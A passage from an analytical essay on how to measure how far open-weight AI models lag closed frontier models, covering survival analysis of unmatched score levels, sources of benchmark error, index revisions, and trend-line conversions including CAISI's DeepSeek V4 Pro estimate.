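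| 149 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 8.4 |
| 151 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 5.0 |
| 152 and 153 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | None yet | Over 6.3 |
| 154 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | None yet | Over 5.5 |
| 155 to 159 | Four models, February to April 2026 | None yet | Over 1.1 to over 3.7 |

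The study reports backward-looking lags, which are dated by the follower's release. Dated this way, the table's lags are 7.6 months for January 2026 and 8.0, 8.4 and 5.0 months for April.

A forward-looking lag is dated to the leader's release and measures how long open models take to match a new closed one. This is usually what people want to know, for example when they're planning for a new capability to become freely available. Dated this way, the same four lags fall in June 2025 (7.6 months), August 2025 (8.0 and 8.4) and November 2025 (5.0).

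Plotted forward, the lag seems to fall from about eight months to five, but this leaves out two levels that open models had not yet matched. Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to reach both, along with a lower level that open models had matched. The two higher levels had already gone unmatched for 6.3 months. Even if an open model had reached both the next day, the average lag for Gemini 3 Pro's three levels would have been 5.9 months, and any later match would raise it.

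Dropping unmatched levels always lowers recent forward-looking lags. Suppose that half of all levels take four months to match and half take ten, and that this never changes. Among the levels that closed models first reached eight months ago, only the four-month ones have been matched, so the measured lags average four months instead of the true seven. An analyst who plotted these lags would wrongly report that followers were catching up faster.

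The study uses backward-looking lags to avoid this. A lag enters the data only on the day it ends, so the estimate for any date leaves out the lags still unfinished on that date, and today's estimate is comparable with earlier ones.

A backward-looking lag has the disadvantage of reacting late. While open models were failing to match o1's advance on WeirdML, the score levels they hadn't reached added nothing to the data. Those levels could appear as long lags only once an open model had matched them. If open developers stopped releasing models, there would be no new lags and the trend would end at its last value. Epoch's daily method would show such a halt, because its lag grows every day until the follower improves.

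### Using the levels that nobody has matched yet

An unfinished lag is a censored observation that still carries information. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They handle it with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. Survival analysis uses both completed and censored cases, as *A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data* (2024) explains.

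For each level, an analyst records whether the follower has matched it and how long that took, or how long the level has been open if there is no match yet. This keeps detail about timing that would be lost by asking only whether the follower matched each level within, say, six months. *CleanSurvival* (2025), a paper on preparing data for survival models, warns of this loss when the problem is reduced to a yes-or-no question. The six-month question also has no answer yet for a level that has been open for five months.

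The Kaplan–Meier estimator, one of the standard tools, keeps the timing. It estimates S(t), the share of levels that remain unmatched t months after the leader reached them:

S(t) = product of (1 − d / n) over every lag up to t at which a match occurred

Here d is the number of levels matched at exactly that lag, and n is the number still unmatched and under observation just before it. A level that was not matched while under observation counts in n only at lags up to the length of time it was observed.

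Take five invented levels, observed on 1 September 2026.

| Level | Leader reached it | Follower reached it | Clock (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 January 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 7 |
| 45% | 1 February 2025 | 1 December 2025 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 August 2025 | 1 December 2025 | 4 |
| 55% | 1 September 2025 | Not yet | Over 12 |
| 60% | 1 April 2026 | Not yet | Over 5 |

The calculation goes through the matches from the shortest lag to the longest:

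1. At four months, all five levels are under observation and the follower matches one. The unmatched share falls to 4/5, or 80%.
2. At five months, the 60% level leaves the calculation. The share stays at 80%, because nobody has matched that level.
3. At seven months, three levels remain and the follower matches one. The share falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%.
4. At ten months, two levels remain and the follower matches one. The share falls to 53% × 1/2, or 27%.
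5. At twelve months, the 55% level leaves the calculation and the estimate ends.

The unmatched share first drops below half at ten months, so the estimated median lag is ten months. The three finished lags alone have a median of seven months. Treating the other two levels as matched on 1 September also gives a median of seven, because it adds a five-month lag that nobody has observed. The estimate stops at twelve months, when 27% of levels are still unmatched, so calculating a mean lag requires assuming how long those levels take to match.

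No published estimate of the lag between AI developers appears to use this method. One could be made from the public data for *How far behind are open models*, which already marks pending levels in its charts.

A survival estimate wouldn't always change the median lag much. For the twelve ECI levels above, only four of which have been matched, the Kaplan–Meier median is 8.0 months, compared with 7.8 for the finished lags alone. None of the eight unmatched levels had been open for longer than 6.3 months, so they provide little evidence about whether a typical lag is eight months or twelve. By the time the estimated share of levels still unmatched drops below half, the estimate depends on just three levels.

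The method also assumes that new levels will take about as long to match as old ones did. If open models are falling further behind, the unmatched levels will take longer than the matched ones did, and the estimate will be too short. The standard formula for the estimate's uncertainty treats the levels as independent, but one release can affect several levels. The lags at 151, 152 and 153 all start on the same day, with Gemini 3 Pro, and those at 150 and 151 both end with Kimi K2.6. Splitting the grid into half-points would roughly double the number of levels without adding any releases. A bootstrap that redraws whole releases, with all the levels each one crossed, would better reflect the uncertainty.

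## Where error in the scores comes from

Under the tie rule, Kimi K2.6's lag ranged from five months to zero, depending on how much random error one assumes in the scores. Running the same test again typically changes a score by a point or two, while changing the software around the model can shift it by as much as 15 points. More runs reduce only some of these errors.

### Running the same test again

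A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It normally picks each token at random from the likely ones, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The resulting variation in its total score is called run-to-run variance.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. They tested three open-weight models with two agent programs (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and two randomness settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations on the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. For each combination, the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5, and the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2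 to 6.0 points apart. Qwen3-32B, for example, averaged 23.9% with one of the programs, and its individual runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%.

Many published scores for agents come from a single run. If each of two scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so two equally able models will differ by three points or more about 16% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester needs nine runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of two points, and 36 runs of each to have the same chance of detecting a difference of one point.

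Scores on agent tasks are prone to vary between runs because one early difference changes every later step. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file for the code it needed and failed the task, while the other searched a whole directory and solved it. Both runs used a temperature of zero, at which a model should always pick the most likely token, but small numerical differences in the server's calculations can change which token it picks. A temperature of zero didn't reduce the variance between runs, but it did lower some scores. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

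A model's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, includes a task on which one model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.68 out of 1, although the testers reset the software to the same state before each run. These differences mostly cancel out over a whole benchmark. In six runs on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bug-fixing tasks, *SWE-agent* (2024) found that GPT-4 solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. But across the six runs it solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so it was solving rather different tasks each time.

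Chance errors on individual questions cancel out less on a short test. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested small reasoning models on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, where one question is worth 3.3 points. Their text gives a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 points, but most values in their results table are between 2 and 8. The table is more believable, because the largest possible standard deviation on 30 questions is 9.1 points, for a model with a 50% chance on every question.

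One of these models, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, its standard deviation was 0.3 points. Other developers had trained the same model further and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement when they averaged repeated runs. An analyst who measured lags from the original scores would have recorded progress that probably didn't happen.

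### The limited number of questions

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its makers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on the whole pool. For n unrelated questions, each answered once and marked right or wrong, it is

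standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, has 198 questions. A model that answers 90% of them correctly has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 94%.

This standard error already includes run-to-run variance. To separate the two parts, suppose that the model has some fixed chance of answering each question correctly. The chances differ between questions, and the answer to any one question also varies around its chance. If the model answers every question K times, then

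variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

More runs reduce only the second term in the brackets, while more questions reduce both. How much 16 runs help therefore depends on how the model gets to 90%. The next table shows three possibilities for GPQA Diamond.

| How the model reaches 90% | Standard error, 1 run | 16 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
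| It gets the same 90% of questions right every time | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| It always gets 80% right and has a 50% chance on the rest | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| It has a 90% chance on every question | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, since models find some questions easy and are unsure about others. There, asking each question sixteen times instead of once reduces the standard error only from 2.1 to 1.5 points. Asking four times as many questions once each would reduce it to 1.1. But writing another 594 questions of the same kind is hard, so testers add runs instead. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, they usually run GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the results.

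The error in real models' scores on SWE-bench Verified can be split in the same way, into variation between runs and the choice of questions. Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, averaged 63.5% with one agent program. The formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for a single run, and the measured standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points. Subtracting the variance between runs from the total variance leaves a standard error of 1.9 points from the choice of questions, so repeated runs could remove only about a quarter of the total variance. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 23.9%, they could remove about half.

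When a lag is measured on a single benchmark, the choice of questions adds error only if the analyst generalizes beyond those questions. It adds none to the claim that a follower reached 90% on these 198 questions, because they are the whole population. It does add error to a claim about scientific ability in general, although some of that error cancels when the leader and the follower answer the same questions.

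The formulas also assume that the questions are unrelated. When they are related, a score based on many questions can be far less precise than the formulas suggest. A reading test might include a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. When Miller recalculated the standard error to account for related questions, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. For MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, each given in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

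### Prompts, agent software and hosting

Two testers can use the same questions and still measure different things, though the effect is small on simple tests. Epoch AI found that four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond used different prompts and temperatures. When Epoch varied these settings on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much. Epoch also found that developers' own GPQA scores for models released between 2023 and 2025 mostly agreed with its scores.

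On agent tasks, the software around the model, often called a scaffold or harness, has a much larger effect. It supplies the prompts and tools and controls what the model sees at each step. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* shows the two models' scores ranging from about 55% to 72% across three scaffolds.

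A 15-point difference between harnesses can reverse a comparison. Suppose a leader's model scores 65% with a common harness, which testers use for every model, and 80% with one tailored to it. A follower's model that scored 70% would be five points ahead of the first score and ten points behind the second.

A common harness makes the comparison fairer, but it may lower the score of a model built to work with other software. A harness tailored to each model gives a better measure of what that model can do, although its designers can also tune it to the benchmark. Mixing the two is the worst choice for measuring a lag. If the leaders' scores come from tailored harnesses and the followers' from a common one, the measured lag will be too long.

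A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench tasks on a single attempt with one agent program, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. A developer that publishes the second number reports a score 18.5 points higher for the same model. Leaving out tasks can change a score too. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks because of technical problems with the rest. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

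Open-weight models have an additional source of error, because anyone can host them and hosts make mistakes. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies and found that every model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or unfinished answers. Others allowed fewer tokens than they advertised, so the model ran out of tokens before it reached an answer. When testers used gpt-oss on Amazon's service through the reseller OpenRouter, the setting for how long the model should reason didn't reach the model, so it performed the same at all three levels.

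The programmer Simon Willison traces such problems to how developers release open models. They often publish the weights with loose instructions for a single platform and leave others to convert them. One common conversion is quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Knowing a host's quantization isn't enough to predict performance, because the host can also get the model's tool-calling format slightly wrong.

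These mistakes nearly always lower the score, and they affect followers more than leaders when the followers are open-weight models, so they make the measured lag too long. The effect should be largest just after a release, since Epoch found that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. But Epoch's experiment probably overstates the problem for published scores, because it counted failed requests as wrong answers. Epoch normally resolves such errors before publishing a score in its public database.

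Using the developer's own service is not always an easy solution, because testers may not want to send it private questions, and scores can depend on the interface even there. MiniMax, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reported that scores on tau-bench, a test with a simulated user, differed by 23 points between its own interface and the standard one most testers use.

Hardware may also affect scores, but the evidence is less clear. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters and found differences of up to eight points on AIME 2024. If they averaged ten runs per cluster, as they did in most of their AIME tests, chance alone would typically produce a gap of three to six points between the highest and lowest cluster averages.

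### From benchmark scores to the index

An index such as the ECI reduces some of this noise by combining benchmarks. How far an error in one benchmark's score shifts the capability it implies depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slopes of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for the puzzle test ARC-AGI. Near a score of 50%, one ECI point corresponds to about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. A run-to-run error of 1.5 percentage points would therefore shift the implied capability by about 0.75 ECI points on WeirdML and 0.3 on ARC-AGI.

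A larger error comes from models' uneven strengths, and repeated runs can't remove it. A model that is better at coding than at puzzles will score above the curve on some benchmarks and below it on others. Epoch's method estimates the size of these deviations separately for each benchmark. It first assumes that their standard deviation is typically around 10 percentage points near the middle of the scale, then adjusts this to the data. Ten percentage points correspond to 5 ECI points on WeirdML and 1.9 on ARC-AGI.

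Epoch scores a model only if it has results between 10% and 90% on at least four benchmarks. If a model had results on four benchmarks like WeirdML, with independent deviations of this size, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With four like ARC-AGI, the standard deviation would be about one point. Both figures assume that Epoch knows the benchmarks' difficulties exactly, so the real uncertainty is larger. Results on more benchmarks would reduce this uncertainty, but running each benchmark another ten times would hardly change it.

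### How the same models' scores changed in five months

The index also changes over time. The next table compares the same models' scores in two editions of Epoch AI's data, one from its US–China comparison, which runs to December 2025, and the other from its May 2026 analysis. The published intervals are in brackets.

| Model | December 2025 edition | May 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
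| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 (151.50–159.37) | 153.45 (150.79–161.36) | −0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.87 (150.33–156.36) | 150.94 (143.97–157.85) | −1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 (148.77–157.16) | 153.72 (150.93–161.15) | +1.69 |
| GPT-5.1 | 150.24 (148.43–151.94) | 149.71 (146.98–156.51) | −0.53 |
| o3 | 146.76 (144.48–148.80) | 147.27 (144.19–154.26) | +0.51 |
| Qwen3-Max | 145.28 (139.81–153.20) | 144.94 (139.82–159.43) | −0.34 |
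| Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.05 (142.80–146.99) | 145.60 (142.44–152.09) | +0.55 |
| o4-mini | 144.92 (142.46–147.04) | 146.91 (143.73–153.62) | +1.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.60 (140.97–147.18) | 146.46 (143.27–152.46) | +1.86 |

Across sixteen leading models that appear in both editions, scores changed by an average of 0.8 points, up or down. Half changed by about half a point or less, but five changed by more than a point.

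New results and refitting probably explain much of this, but Epoch also changed how it grouped some results. It listed GPT-5.2 Pro under GPT-5.2 in December and separately in May. The scale's fixed points can also shift other models' scores. GPT-5 always scores 150, so if new results made it look weaker, its score would stay the same and the other models' scores would rise.

Shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't affect a lag under the exact rule, because that rule uses only the order of the scores. The order did change, however, between the December and May editions. GPT-5.2 came out three weeks after Gemini 3 Pro. In the December edition it scored almost two points lower, so it didn't set a record, but in the May edition it is slightly ahead. Among the Chinese models, Qwen3-Max had the highest score in December but was behind DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking in May.

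These revisions are large enough to change a published lag. In the older edition, the best Chinese score on 1 December 2025 was Qwen3-Max's 145.28, so the threshold with Epoch's one-point margin was 146.28. American models first passed that with o3 on 16 April, 7.5 months earlier. In the newer edition, the best Chinese score on the same date was DeepSeek-V3.2's 146.46, so the threshold was 147.46. American models first passed that with o3-pro on 10 June, which gives a lag of 5.7 months. Both calculations use the same models and release dates.

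Another weakness of a fixed margin is that it depends on the size of a point. Epoch AI notes that it may revisit the reference points that set its scale as it adds models and benchmarks. If it does, a one-point margin could represent a different amount of capability than before.

The intervals are wider in the May edition, probably mostly because Epoch changed how it fixes the scale. Epoch now uses a Bayesian model instead of the bootstrap. The new method gives a range of plausible scores for each AI model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores it treats as exact. To tell whether the scores have become more precise, one would have to run the same method on both sets of data.

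### Why record scores tend to be too high

Even if every score were equally likely to be too high or too low, the records would tend to be too high. Suppose a developer releases several equally good models. Each score equals their shared ability plus a random error, and the model with the highest error sets the record. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the record will on average exceed the models' true ability by the following amounts.

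| Equally good models tested | Average excess of the best score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

Repeated runs of one model show the same effect, because their scores differ only by chance. In the experiment on SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-32B's best run scored 26.4%, which is 2.5 points, or 1.8 standard deviations, above its average of 23.9%. DeepSWE-preview's best run scored 32.4%, one standard deviation above its average of 31.4%. A developer that ran a benchmark ten times and published the best result would therefore usually overstate its model's score by one to two standard deviations.

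Score errors can distort a lag when the two sides have different numbers of models, because the best of many scores tends to be inflated more than the best of a few. In an invented example, the leader's models have a true ability of 150 from 1 January and 153 from 1 May, and the follower's have a true ability of 151 from 1 August. Each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of two points, so the best of ten scores will be 3.1 points too high on average. The table gives the lag on 1 August under the exact rule, assuming each record is too high by exactly its average amount.

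| Models tested per release date | Leader's records | Follower's record | Lag on 1 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on each side | 150, 153 | 151 | 3 months |
| Ten leader models, one follower model | 153.1, 156.1 | 151 | 7 months |
| One leader model, ten follower models | 150, 153 | 154.1 | 0 |
| Ten on each side | 153.1, 156.1 | 154.1 | 3 months |

Testing more of the leader's models makes the measured lag too long, because the leader seems to have reached each score earlier than it really did. Testing more of the follower's models makes the measured lag too short. These errors cancel on average when the same number of similar models is tested from each developer.

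The best score overstates ability less when models differ in ability, as real models usually do. With two equally good models, the higher score is 0.56 standard deviations too high on average. If one model is two standard deviations better than the other, the higher score exceeds the better model's ability by only 0.05 on average. Shared error also reduces the bias, because an error that raises every model's score equally doesn't change which one scores highest. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average excess for ten equally good models falls from 1.54 standard deviations to 0.69.

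Still, frontier models sometimes have nearly equal scores. Four closed models released between August and November 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) have scores between 149.71 and 150.21 in the May table. If all four were equally good and each score had an independent error of one point, the highest score would be about one point too high on average. An open-weight model would then have to reach that inflated score to count as a match.

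It isn't obvious whether leaders or followers gain more from lucky scores in published comparisons. Many developers release open-weight models, which gives followers many chances at a lucky score. But Epoch's staff report that open models are slow to evaluate because it takes time to find a reliable host, so a new open model may have no score for some time. A study could reduce the uncertainty by reporting how many models it tested on each side.

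### What averaging removes

Averaging repeated runs reduces run-to-run variance. If one run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of nine runs has a standard error of 0.5. Averaging also reduces how much lucky runs inflate a record score, provided the tester averages before choosing the record-holder, or retests the record-holder and discards the old result. Averaging the old result with new runs would keep some of the luck.

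Running a benchmark more times doesn't reduce the error that comes from its choice of questions. A model that happens to be good at the particular 198 questions in GPQA Diamond will be just as good at them on the sixteenth run. Adding questions or benchmarks does reduce this error, provided that they aren't close copies of the existing ones.

Averaging over runs or benchmarks doesn't correct an error that is the same every time. If a host cuts off a model's long answers, it will do so in every run and on every benchmark that needs them. Averaging over several hosts would help only if some of them run the model properly, and even then the average would include the faulty ones, so the tester has to find and fix the fault.

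Averaging over many models does not remove an error that affects only one side of the comparison. Suppose that poor hosting takes two points off every open-weight model's score and that each score also has an independent random error of two points. Over twenty models, the random error in the average shrinks to 0.4 points, but the average is still two points too low. A bootstrap that redraws these scores would give a narrow interval around the wrong value, because every score it draws from includes the hosting error.

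## Converting score differences into months with a trend line

The leader's staircase turns small score differences into large jumps in the lag. Some analysts replace it with a straight line through the leader's record-holders. If the line rises by b points a year, and a follower's score is G points below it on the day the follower comes out, then

lag = G / b

The formula holds because the line was at the follower's score G / b years earlier. For example, a follower 7 points below a line that rises 14 points a year is half a year behind.

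An error in the gap changes the lag by the error divided by the slope, so at 14 points a year an error of one point is worth about 26 days. The slope is uncertain too. For small errors,

change in lag ≈ (change in gap) / b − G × (change in slope) / b²

Dividing both sides by the lag, G / b, turns this into percentages. If the gap is 10% too large, the lag is 10% too long, and if the slope is 10% too steep, the lag is about 10% too short. When the two errors are independent, their squares add:

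(SD of lag / lag)² ≈ (SD of gap / gap)² + (SD of slope / slope)²

A 15% error in the score gap and a 10% error in the trend line's slope combine to give an 18% error in the lag, most of which comes from the gap.

The two errors aren't fully independent if the gap is measured to the line itself. A least-squares line always passes through the average date and average score of the models it was fitted to, so changing the slope tilts the line around that point. The lag is therefore nearly the same at any slope for a follower whose score is close to that average, and depends more on the slope for followers with much higher or lower scores.

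### An eight-point gap on the ECI

Epoch AI fitted such a line to the 13 models, all of them closed, that set a record on the ECI between September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, so the average gap of eight points between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 converts to 6.9 months. The gap's 90% interval of 7 to 11 points converts to 6.0 to 9.4 months.

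Epoch's staircase method gave a lag of six months for the same period under the exact rule and four months under the tie rule. The trend-line conversion is best compared with the six-month figure, because it counts the whole gap and makes no allowance for near misses. The tie rule worked much like a margin of two to three points, which at this slope equals 1.7 to 2.6 months, about the difference between Epoch's two figures.

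An interval for the lag should be based on the interval for the score gap, not the interval for one model's score. Kimi K2.6's interval in the May 2026 data would convert to over nine months, but much of that error probably cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

The line can also date individual models. The next table uses the index scores that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, which differ slightly from the May scores. The last column applies the exact rule to the same scores.

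| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | Line passed this score | Lag from the line (months) | Lag from the staircase (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.22 | 20 June 2025 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 150.85 | 27 August 2025 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.00 | 31 August 2025 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.02 | 26 September 2025 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
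| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.33 | 10 February 2026 | 5.1 | 4.4 |

The main advantage of the trend line is that small score revisions change the lag only slightly. GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 in the May data, just below GPT-5, and the exact rule gave it a lag of 8.0 months. In the September data, its score was 0.91 points higher, above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and its lag under the exact rule fell to 4.6 months. Measured from the trend line, the same revision changes the lag by only 24 days.

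An analyst gets this benefit only by measuring the gap to the line rather than to the best model of the day. When Kimi K2.6 came out, it trailed the best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, by 7.6 points, which converts to 6.5 months. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days later and raised the gap to 10.7 points, or 9.2 months. The line rose by only a tenth of a point in those three days. Epoch's eight-point gap is less sensitive to the timing of a single release because it is an average over 148 days.

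The line gives longer lags than the staircase for all five models because it keeps rising between record-holders' releases, while the staircase stays flat until the next one. Both match the record-holders' scores on their release dates. The line passed Kimi K2.6's score of 151 points on 31 August 2025, but no closed model scored that high until Gemini 3 Pro in November. Kimi K2.6's lag of 7.6 months from the line therefore includes 11 weeks in which no closed model had reached its score.

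The trend line can also misplace the models that set the frontier. GPT-5 Pro had the highest score on the index when it came out in October 2025, but it was two points below the line, so its measured lag is 1.8 months. OpenAI's o1 was above the line in December 2024, so its lag is minus 1.4 months. The 13 record-holders typically differ from their own trend line by about 1.2 points, or one month. A one-month difference hardly matters for an average lag of seven months, but it makes the method a poor way to compare two companies that take turns in the lead.

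### The slope depends on the models and years fitted

Anyone using the formula has to choose which models to fit the line to. The next table converts the same eight-point gap into months using different slopes. The first three are Epoch AI's published slopes, and the last three are least-squares fits to the scores in its tables.

| Line fitted to | Points per year | Eight points in months |
|---|---|---|
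| Non-reasoning record-holders, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 16 |
| Reasoning record-holders, September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 | 6.9 |
| All record-holders after April 2024, data to December 2025 | 15.5 | 6.2 |
| Record-holders from GPT-5 on, September 2026 scores | 16.7 | 5.8 |
| Record-holders from o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro, September 2026 scores | 14.3 | 6.7 |
| Record-holders from o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro, May 2026 scores | 12.3 | 7.8 |

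The last two rows cover the same twelve months, but their slopes differ because Epoch's scores changed between the two editions. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.35 to 161.71, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped being a record-holder. The eight-point gap comes from the May edition, so the May slope is arguably the best one for converting it to months. That slope gives the longest lag of any recent fit.

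A confidence interval for the slope doesn't account for this choice. The usual regression formula, applied to the 13 reasoning models, gives a 90% interval of about 13.1 to 15.3 points a year, which excludes three of the other four recent slopes in the table. Epoch AI resampled the data and refitted the line each time to get a wider interval of 13 to 18 for its earlier slope of 15.5, but this interval also narrowly excludes the May slope.

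The formula also assumes that the leader improved at a steady rate over the whole period it covers. The same earlier analysis found that two straight segments fitted the frontier better than one, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024. The 90% interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

A follower that came out soon after such a change can get very different lags depending on the method. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.12 in December 2024. The line for reasoning models, extended backwards, reaches that score in May 2024, which gives a lag of 7.0 months, but the best model on the index in May was GPT-4o, with a score below 129. The line for non-reasoning models gives 2.5 months, and the staircase gives 3.4. In a case like this, the staircase is the better choice because it uses only scores that some model had reached.

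If the leader barely improves, the divisor is close to zero and the formula becomes unreliable. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the record rose by 0.32 points. At that pace, a one-point gap would convert to a lag of about three years.

Small score errors also turn into large errors in months when scores on a single benchmark approach 100%. If the best score rises from 95% to 96% in a year, an error of one percentage point changes the estimated lag by twelve months. Indexes partly avoid this problem by adding harder benchmarks and using a scale without a fixed maximum.

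The score gap can also widen while the lag stays the same if the leader starts improving faster. A follower that is always eight months behind trails by 4 points when the leader gains 6 points a year, and by 9.3 points when the leader gains 14. A growing score gap therefore does not by itself show that followers are falling further behind in time.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The best-known official estimate of the lag also comes with trend lines. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. On 1 May it reported that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

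CAISI combined results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats the AI models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions. In the version CAISI chose, the probability that model i solves task j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because difficulty is the only parameter for each task. The ECI's formula also has a slope for each benchmark. CAISI chose the one-parameter model because it was easy to use and predicted results well. CAISI gave equal weight to its five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. It also ran the models with the same agent software and comparable token budgets.

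The fitted capabilities are on a scale like chess ratings. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. It should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

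CAISI then plotted the scores by release date and fitted least-squares trend lines to the frontier models. It explains the eight-month lag in two ways. The American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly that long on the chart, and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 8.5 months earlier.

CAISI gives no interval for the eight months, but its scores allow a rough estimate of one part of the uncertainty. It doesn't state GPT-5's score, so this estimate assumes that GPT-5 matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's 800, with the same error of 28 points. On that assumption, the American frontier gained 460 points in the 8.5 months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or 54 a month. If the two models' errors are independent, the difference between their scores has an error of about 40 points, which is worth 0.7 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro's error alone is worth 0.5 months.

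Scores rose by about 33 points a month from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by about 103 points a month after that. The slower pace is probably the better one to use, because the comparison concerns the months just after GPT-5. At that pace, the 40 points equal 1.2 months. The full gap of 460 points would equal a lag of 13.8 months at the slower pace or 4.5 months at the faster one.

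The choice of benchmarks matters more than the error in the scores. On DeepSeek's self-reported benchmarks, its model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and included two that developers had little or no chance to train on. The lag varied widely by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96% of the problems from one university mathematics contest, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 and the same as GPT-5.5 within rounding, but only 46% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5.5 solved 79%. Giving mathematics more weight would have shortened the lag.

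The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that the gap between the countries widens in CAISI's chart but holds fairly steady in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It also suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The two indexes use different benchmarks and scales, so the gap can differ between them without an error in either. But if CAISI's two lines diverge, the lag between them changes with the date, and "about eight months" describes only one part of the chart.

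### CAISI's later reports

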